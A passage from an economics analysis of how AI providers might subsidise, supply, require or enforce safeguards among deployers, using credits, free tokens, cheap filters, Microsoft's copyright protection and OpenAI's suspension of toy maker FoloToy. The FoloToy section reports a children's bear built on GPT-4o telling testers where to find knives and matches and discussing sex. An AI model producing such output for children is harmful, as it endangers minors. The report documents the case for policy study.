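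Google relies on developers' own statements for some rules. Developers may certify their own apps after testing them on at least one device with each of the listed chips. The pages don't set a fine for a false certificate, but a game that comes out late on Android loses the lower rate for six months. That would cost the developer about $225,000 for a game with $10 million a year in one-time sales.

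To get the lower rate, an app has to meet every rule that applies to it, which weakens the incentive to meet any single rule. Suppose passkeys would cost a developer $5,000, the remaining rules would cost $60,000, and the lower rate is worth $50,000. The developer would stay out, so the programme wouldn't give it any reason to add passkeys. A separate $5,000 discount for adding passkeys would cover that cost.

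### What a developer saves

Every developer already pays only 10% on its first $1 million of annual earnings, and the programme rate applies only to earnings above that amount. Smaller developers therefore gain nothing in fees from joining. The table gives the savings for developers whose sales are all one-time purchases by new users in regions where the programme is running, excluding billing fees:

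| Annual sales | Fees outside the programme | Fees inside | Saving | Saving as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $0 | 0% |
| $2 million | $300,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 | 2.5% |
| $10 million | $1,900,000 | $1,450,000 | $450,000 | 4.5% |
| $100 million | $19,900,000 | $14,950,000 | $4,950,000 | 4.95% |

The developer with $2 million in sales pays 10% on the first million and 15% instead of 20% on the second, which saves it $50,000. It would save the same amount if all its users were existing ones. If half of its sales above $1 million came from subscriptions, it would save only $25,000, because the fee on subscriptions is 10% in any case. A developer that sells only subscriptions saves nothing, regardless of its sales.

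If the required work cost $100,000 a year regardless of the app's size, a developer would need $3 million in one-time sales to break even. The largest developers get the most money, as with the uniform rates for deployers of different sizes, and they may have already met most of the rules.

Google tells developers that Level Up can promote their games in the store as well as lower their fees, whereas the programme for apps does not affect store ranking. If many games join, it will be hard to tell how much of that is due to the lower fee.

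### How the discounts differ from the restaurant tariff

Yu and colleagues' game company pays the restaurant for each player and recovers the money through a fixed fee. Visa, Mastercard and Google instead only lower a fee that stays above zero, so fake transactions lose money. At Mastercard's 2005 credit card rate, a shop that put through a fake $100 order would have paid about $2 in fees, far more than the 5 cents DCAP offers. A game developer that bought $100 of its own virtual goods would still lose $15 to Google's fee, down from $20.

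None of these discounts comes with a fixed fee that would let the seller recover the cost of the discount. Google gives up $50,000 to the developer with $2 million in sales and can only hope for better apps in return. This may be why the discounts are partial. Under the restaurant tariff, Google would lower its percentage to the cost of handling a sale, or below that if extra sales had a side benefit. It would also charge developers a large sum up front, which few new developers could pay.

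The discounts also reward different work. A restaurant earns more subsidy only if its chargers attract more players, but a shop gets the DCAP discount on every order with good data, even if the data bring in no extra customers. A developer gets 5% on all its one-time sales above the threshold. These schemes are therefore closer to the discount for attested safeguards than to a plain usage subsidy, and this is their most important feature for safeguards that customers never notice.

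Google's programme is a little like the restaurant tariff. A developer in the programme keeps 85 cents of an extra dollar in sales instead of 80, before billing fees, so any improvement that attracts buyers is worth about 6% more to the developer.

### From shops and apps to deployers

Discounts tied to a check can work on a very large scale, and a model provider could apply one to each request as Visa does to each payment. But the provider's checks would be harder to do. A cardholder's bank can compare the billing address a shop sends with the real one it has on file, whereas the provider has no second copy of the travel agency's cancellation terms and might mistake last year's for the current ones.

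Google can count crashes because they happen on phones that run its software, but a model provider couldn't see the refund check in its logs. A provider that followed Google's example would probably pay instead for what its own systems can measure, such as whether a deployer uses the provider's filter.

A model provider would also choose safeguards that benefit itself. Banks gain from the data that shops send, and Google gains from apps that run on more devices. Neither scheme is evidence that a seller would pay to prevent harm to strangers if it bore none of the loss.

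Even a willing provider might not offer a large enough discount. Google's programme takes a quarter off its standard fee for new installs, and Mastercard took a third off the fee on an $80 debit order. To cover the cost of the refund check, a provider would have to take 71% off the travel agency's bill at 5 cents a session.

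## What AI providers pay for, supply or require today

Some AI providers already let certain customers use their models for free, which goes further than a 71% discount. In return they want future business, data or shares in the customer's company, rather than safeguards. They influence safeguards in other ways, by supplying filters free or cheaply, making legal protection depend on precautions, and cutting off customers that break their rules.

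### Credits for startups

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for startups by giving them free credits. A startup with $500,000 in credits can use that amount's worth of tokens before it pays anything. The best offers went to companies in Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley programme that trains and invests in startups.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic are giving away millions in computing power* describes how the two companies increased the credits they offer Y Combinator startups. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced $2 million in credits for each startup in exchange for shares. Anthropic raised its offer from $30,000 to $500,000 and asked for no shares. OpenAI then matched the $500,000 and offered another $1.5 million in exchange for shares. Y Combinator takes about 800 companies a year, so the credits from the two providers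 that require no shares could be worth $800 million a year.

Neither the reported terms nor Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024) include a safeguard requirement. Anthropic grants promotional credits under the 2024 terms at its discretion. Customers can't sell or transfer these credits, which expire after a year unless Anthropic sets another date.

Even without a condition, credits could increase safeguard spending by making the model cheaper to use, but only if they are large. Suppose the travel agency normally pays 5 cents a session and receives $500,000 in credits that last a year. When sessions are free, it reaches 180,000 a month, which would use only $108,000 of the credits over the year. An extra session then costs it nothing, and it spends $4,000 a month on safeguards instead of $1,000.

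With $30,000 in credits, the agency would run out in about four months. Each session it added before then would leave less credit for later ones, so an extra session would still effectively cost it 5 cents. The smaller credit saves the agency money but doesn't change how much it spends on safeguards.

OpenAI's offer of credits for shares is the closest of these to a two-part tariff. The shares serve as the fixed fee, and the startup pays nothing per use until the credits run out. Shares distort spending on safeguards less than the revenue share in Laufer and colleagues' model does. If a safeguard costs $1,500 and brings in $2,000, a startup that gives up 30% of its revenue keeps $1,400, which is less than the cost, so it turns the safeguard down. A startup that gives up 30% of its profit still gains $350, because OpenAI bears part of the cost.

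Free use also encourages waste. 凤凰网科技's *美AI巨头为抢客户大打价格战* (2026), a Chinese account of the Journal's report, says the startup Touchmark received $1 million in credits from the two companies. Its co-founder said this gave it plenty of time to use as many tokens as possible. The same account cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that heavy users of $200-a-month subscriptions can consume tokens worth $8,000 at API prices from Anthropic and $14,000 from OpenAI. These subscription subsidies also grow with use, but they go to users of the providers' own products.

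An ordinary travel agency would probably get no startup credits. Anthropic's *Claude Startups* lists up to $100,000 in extra credits, which startups claim through their investors, but the programme is closed to new applicants. Amii, a Canadian AI institute, offers up to $30,000 through its *Claude for Startups Program*, but only to startups in its courses. *OpenAI for Startups*, an independent guide, reports that OpenAI no longer has an open application for startup credits.

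Large customers can negotiate prices. According to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, Anthropic and OpenAI both give discounts to business customers, though Anthropic is strict once a customer has used up the tokens it bought. A small deployer without investors or a large token budget pays the list price.

### Free tokens for shared data

OpenAI also gives free tokens to some API customers who let it use their inputs and outputs to improve its models. This directly rewards one of the side benefits considered earlier. The offer began in December 2024 and was due to end the following April, but OpenAI extended it, according to its *Good News! Extended*.

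Under the terms in OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, eligible customers get up to 1 million free tokens a day on a group of larger models and up to 10 million on a group of smaller ones. Customers in OpenAI's two lowest usage tiers get a quarter of those amounts. The terms don't require a safeguard.

In the earlier illustration, a session takes 5,000 tokens and costs 5 cents on the most expensive model. One million tokens on that model cover 200 sessions and are worth $10 a day. Ten million tokens on the cheapest model cover 2,000 sessions but are worth only $4.

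The agency has about 4,700 sessions a day, so on the most expensive model it would use up its free tokens early each morning, and OpenAI would bill later sessions at the normal rate. The offer is worth about $300 a month to the agency, but if a safeguard attracted another 100 sessions, the agency would pay the normal rate for all of them. A deployer with only 50 sessions a day would pay nothing for an extra session, so the offer could affect how much it spends on safeguards.

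The free tokens also give a rough idea of what data are worth to OpenAI. If a customer would have bought those 200 sessions anyway, OpenAI gives up about 5 cents in revenue for each conversation it receives, so it presumably values the data and any goodwill at least that highly. The daily limit fits the earlier point that extra conversations may be worth less than the first ones, but OpenAI may simply want to control its costs.

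Customers that use Zero Data Retention, a setting under which OpenAI doesn't store their data, can't join, so a deployer that wants the free tokens has to give up that privacy safeguard. It must also have permission to share the data and keep confidential information out of what it shares. For the agency, whose customers type in names and booking numbers, removing these details could cost more than $300 a month.

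OpenAI promises 30 days' notice before it ends the programme, but the $60,000 safeguard in the earlier example needed four months of subsidy.

Two smaller offers come closer to what a safeguard subsidy would need. Under the first, OpenAI charges customers less to use a model they have trained through reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards the model for good answers, if they share the data. The discount depends on something the deployer has done, and the total saving grows with use, but OpenAI gives it in exchange for data rather than for funding safeguards.

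Under the other offer, OpenAI has processed up to seven evaluation runs a week for free if the customer shares them. The agency could have used these to test its chatbot on refund questions, and the benefit wouldn't have depended on attracting more travellers. But the offer was tied to OpenAI's Evals platform, and *OpenAI's June 2026 Platform Deprecations* (2026) reports that OpenAI scheduled the platform to close on 30 November 2026.

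### Paying chatbot makers for engagement

For a short time, OpenAI went beyond free use and paid people whose custom GPTs attracted users. Custom GPTs were versions of ChatGPT that anyone could set up with their own instructions and files. In January 2024, OpenAI announced in *Introducing the GPT Store* that makers in the United States would earn money based on how much people engaged with their GPTs.

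OpenAI based GPT makers' pay on engagement but didn't publish an amount. A GPT could appear in the store only if it complied with OpenAI's usage policies and its maker verified a name or website. OpenAI reviewed GPTs with both software and human staff. It announced no extra pay for safeguards beyond these requirements.

The plan avoided some of the problems with paying API customers. People had to sign in to ChatGPT to use a GPT, and OpenAI ran the whole service, so it could count users the way the game company counts players. A maker could still have opened extra accounts, but couldn't have invented sessions in its own records.

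GPT makers had few safeguards to spend money on. They could improve a GPT's instructions or upload more accurate documents, but they couldn't hire someone to check its answers because, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, makers can't read users' conversations. Payment for engagement could also discourage useful limits. A GPT that advised a distressed user to stop chatting and call a doctor would probably earn less than one that kept the conversation going.

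OpenAI began paying a small group of GPT makers in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI's launches program to pay developers based on usage* notes that OpenAI didn't disclose who they were or how it would share revenue. A forum thread, *What is the status with GPT store revenue share*, quotes OpenAI as saying it paid by usage, had chosen makers of popular GPTs and wasn't accepting others. In another thread, *Guidance for GPT Store builders outside the US*, a forum member asked whether makers in Europe could expect to join, and another replied that OpenAI wasn't extending the payments to anyone else.

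OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs, on 11 December 2026 for most users, and moving makers to plugins, which also combine instructions, files and connected apps. The retirement doesn't show that paying makers based on usage failed. Without the rates or any before-and-after figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the payments improved the GPTs.

### No discount for safeguards

No major AI provider appears to publish a lower price for deployers that install a safeguard. Some offers are similar. OpenAI, for example, gives some maintainers of open-source software API credits and access to Codex Security, its tool for finding flaws in code. This supports work that protects many others, but applicants qualify by proving they maintain a project and don't have to show they have fixed anything.

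OpenAI has also begun to let some customers pay only when the AI succeeds (The Next Web, *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works*). If the travel agency paid only for correctly answered questions, OpenAI would have an incentive to improve the model after signing, an incentive that the charge-with-subsidy tariff removes. But the agency would no longer pay for failed sessions, so a wrong answer would cost it slightly less than before.

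Microsoft says it may charge separately for content filtering on some models in its Azure cloud service, and customers can switch the filtering off. A deployer could therefore save money by removing this safeguard, the opposite of the incentive a safeguard discount would create.

Providers may have good reasons not to offer such discounts, since safeguards like the refund check don't increase use of their models and are hard to verify. Building a safeguard once and giving every customer access to it can be cheaper for a provider.

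### Free and cheaper filters

OpenAI offers all its API customers free use of its Moderation API, which screens text and images for material such as hate, sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the tool to developers, who can also request moderation scores along with a model's reply.

A free tool lowers the cost of the safeguard itself, so it can help even if users never notice it. Suppose that each month, abusive messages cost the agency $600 in staff time and a filter that stops them costs $2,000. If the filter doesn't affect the number of sessions, no payment per session will make it worth buying. If the price falls to $400, the agency buys it.

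Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has made a price cut of about this size. Its Bedrock Guardrails are filters that customers can set up to block harmful content, hide personal data or refuse chosen topics. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (AWS, 2024) announced that the price of content filters would fall by 80% and that of topic filters by 85%, both to $0.15 per 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each. The old prices were therefore $0.75 and $1.

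The agency could use a topic filter to decline legal questions. If each session runs to about 20,000 characters, 140,000 sessions contain 2.8 million text units. Filtering them would have cost $2,800 a month at the old price and costs $420 at the new one. As in the earlier example, suppose that the filter saves $1,200 in refunds and drives away 5,000 sessions, which would have earned the agency $250 at a charge of 5 cents each. Including that lost revenue, the price cut lowers the filter's total cost from $3,050 to $670, which is less than the $1,200 saved, so the agency installs it.

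If the provider also paid a subsidy of 10 cents per session, the lost sessions would cost the agency $1,000. The filter's total cost would then be $1,420, and the agency would go without it. When a safeguard reduces use, a usage subsidy can undo the effect of cutting the safeguard's price.

AWS also sells grounding checks, which compare a chatbot's answer with documents the customer supplies. These could handle part of the refund check, provided the agency keeps its booking conditions up to date. In June 2025, AWS added a filter tier that handles misspellings better and covers up to 60 languages (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics*, 2025). This helps an agency whose customers write from many countries.

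A deployer can also use Guardrails with models from other companies, including OpenAI and Google, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing*. An agency could therefore keep its filters if it changed model providers, so a later price increase by its provider would be less of a risk. Guardrails prices vary by region. In AWS's separate European cloud, topic filters cost about €0.26 per 1,000 text units, or roughly €720 a month for the agency.

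AWS may have found a cheaper way to run these filters, or it may earn more by selling many of them at a low price, so the low price may not be a subsidy. Either way, a company that sells safeguards gains when deployers use them, but a company that sells only tokens may not.

A deployer that uses a free or cheap filter still has to connect it, choose its settings and deal with the harmless messages it blocks. If the filter protects only third parties, even a free one may not be worth an afternoon of a programmer's time to the deployer. Free and cheap tools also have to suit many customers, so they work best against problems that those customers share.

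### Microsoft's copyright protection

A provider can give deployers a stronger reason to install a safeguard by offering something valuable in return. In November 2023, Microsoft extended its Customer Copyright Commitment to companies that build products on its Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft will defend these companies against copyright suits over the model's output and pay any judgment or settlement, but only if they have taken certain precautions.

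For products that generate text or code, Microsoft's published requirements have included:

1. A standing instruction that tells the model not to infringe copyright.
2. Tests designed to find out whether the product reproduces other people's work. The customer must fix any serious problem and keep a report of the results.
3. Filters that detect protected text, published code and attempts to get around the model's rules.

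The protection doesn't cover customers who deliberately try to infringe copyright. When Microsoft adds a requirement for existing products, it generally gives customers six months to comply.

A customer that wants Microsoft's help with a lawsuit must first show that it took the precautions, so Microsoft doesn't have to inspect every product. A deployer that skipped the tests would face no penalty unless it was sued, in which case it would lose its protection. This saves the provider most of the audit costs in the earlier examples, and a deployer gains nothing by faking use.

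The incentive is stronger when the deployer has more to lose. Suppose a copyright case would cost $600,000 and there is a 1% chance of one each year. Protection is then worth $6,000 a year on average, which justifies precautions that cost $4,000. But a small company with $50,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so the protection is worth only about $500 a year to it. If its owner would pay extra to avoid bankruptcy, it might take the precautions anyway.

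An AI provider could offer the travel agency similar protection for mistakes about refunds. The refund check costs $5,000 a month and cuts $1,000 incidents from 14 a month to 2.8. If the agency bought it, the provider would cover any claims from the remaining incidents. With no claims left to pay, the agency would buy the check if at least 36% of incidents led to a claim, compared with 45% without the provider's protection. At 36%, the provider would pay about $1,000 a month.

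If only one harmed traveller in ten made a claim, the protection and the check together would save the agency $1,400. Microsoft's approach suits copyright because publishers and authors can afford lawyers and may search for copies of their work. Travellers who lose a few hundred dollars often don't make a claim, so an offer to cover their claims is worth little to the agency.

Protection also gives a deployer less reason to do anything beyond what Microsoft requires. Microsoft can add requirements, but it has to learn of a new problem first.

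### OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy

The harshest measure is to cut off a deployer's access to the model. FoloToy, a toy maker, sold a $99 talking teddy bear called Kumma that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. In November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that Kumma had told the group's testers where to find knives, pills and matches, and how to light a match, and had discussed sexual practices in detail in longer conversations.

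OpenAI told the group that it had suspended the developer for violating its policies. FoloToy stopped selling all its toys and announced a safety review. It put Kumma back on sale before the end of the month, after what it described as a week of review and testing. Futurism reported that buyers could again choose OpenAI models for the toy.

The suspension didn't depend on a subsidy or a special contract. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* forbids developers to use its services to endanger or sexualise anyone under 18, and makes them responsible for ensuring that their users obey the law. OpenAI has separate guidance for apps that serve minors. A provider can write such rules at little cost, but they deter a deployer only if somebody finds the violations. In this case, outsiders found them by buying the toy and talking to it for long enough.

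FoloToy had access to OpenAI's free moderation tool throughout. That access was not enough to keep sexual content out of its children's toy, whether or not the company used the tool.

A suspension deters a deployer more if it lasts longer and the deployer can't switch to another provider. At 5 cents a session, the agency's chatbot earns $7,000 a month before safeguard costs. If the penalty for skipping the $5,000 refund check were a one-month suspension, the agency would buy the check only if its chance of being caught each month was at least 71%. If it would lose a year's earnings of $84,000, a 6% chance would be enough. A one-week suspension would cost it only about $1,600, so it wouldn't buy the check even if it were certain to be caught.

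These figures exclude damage to reputation and lost sales of other products, which probably mattered more to FoloToy. News reports that its bear had discussed sex with testers would have driven away customers even if the company had kept its access to the model.

The portability that Xie recommends weakens the threat of suspension. A deployer that can switch providers in two days loses only two days' earnings when it is suspended. Providers could close this gap by telling each other about suspensions, but a deployer suspended by mistake would then be shut out by all of them.

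Suspension is also harder to use against a large customer. If a provider makes a profit of 1 cent per session, it loses $200 a month by dropping a deployer with 20,000 monthly sessions, but $100,000 a month by dropping one with 10 million. A small deployer may therefore face stricter enforcement for the same mistake. Suspension can also harm the deployer's users by disabling a product they have already paid for.

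### Comparing the four approaches

| | Who pays | What the provider must check | Small deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for use | Provider | That the use is real | Often miss out on credits, and get fewer free tokens |
| Free or cheap filters | Provider pays for running a free tool; deployer pays to install it | Little, unless it wants to know how deployers use the tool | Get the same tools and prices as others |
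| Conditional protection | Deployer pays for precautions; provider pays covered claims | The precautions, once a claim arrives | Need records, and may have little to protect |
| Loss of access | Deployer, through precautions or lost sales | Whether the product broke the rules | Easier for the provider to drop |

Paying deployers works best when they know better than the provider which safeguards their users need, and those safeguards attract more use. Supplying a safeguard suits a common problem that one filter can handle for thousands of deployers. Conditional protection works well for harms that lead to lawsuits, and the provider doesn't have to carry out routine inspections.

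Cutting off access is appropriate when a product should not be on sale in its current state. A per-conversation payment would have rewarded FoloToy each time a child talked to its unsafe bear. A discount for installing a filter would also have been a poor response, because the toy had told people where to find knives.

### Paying firms to do their duty

A broader objection to paying for safeguards is that the provider rewards companies for meeting duties they already have. A company that sells a product to children has a duty to make it reasonably safe, and a travel agency has a duty not to mislead its customers. Payment may also encourage other companies to put off safety work until somebody offers to pay.

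The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that AI developers must enforce their existing policies on companies that use their APIs and require those companies to moderate content. On this view, a deployer that can't afford basic safeguards shouldn't offer the product.

Paying deployers also wastes money on those that would have acted anyway. Suppose a safeguard costs $5,000, and 80 of a provider's 100 deployers already have it. Paying all 100 would cost $500,000 and add only 20 safeguards, at $25,000 each. Paying only the other 20 would cost $100,000, but the 80 that acted first would get nothing and would have less reason to act early next time.

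The objection is weaker for safeguards beyond what the law requires. An agency might meet its legal duty by testing its chatbot carefully and correcting known mistakes. The refund check goes further and is worth having even if no court would require it, but an agency that paid for it alone would lose money.

Where the law requires a safeguard, the provider can still make it cheaper. A free filter helps a deployer meet its duty without giving it cash to keep. The provider could also charge more to deployers without the safeguard, as Mastercard did with shops that didn't enroll in SecureCode, so that the money comes from those that haven't done the work.
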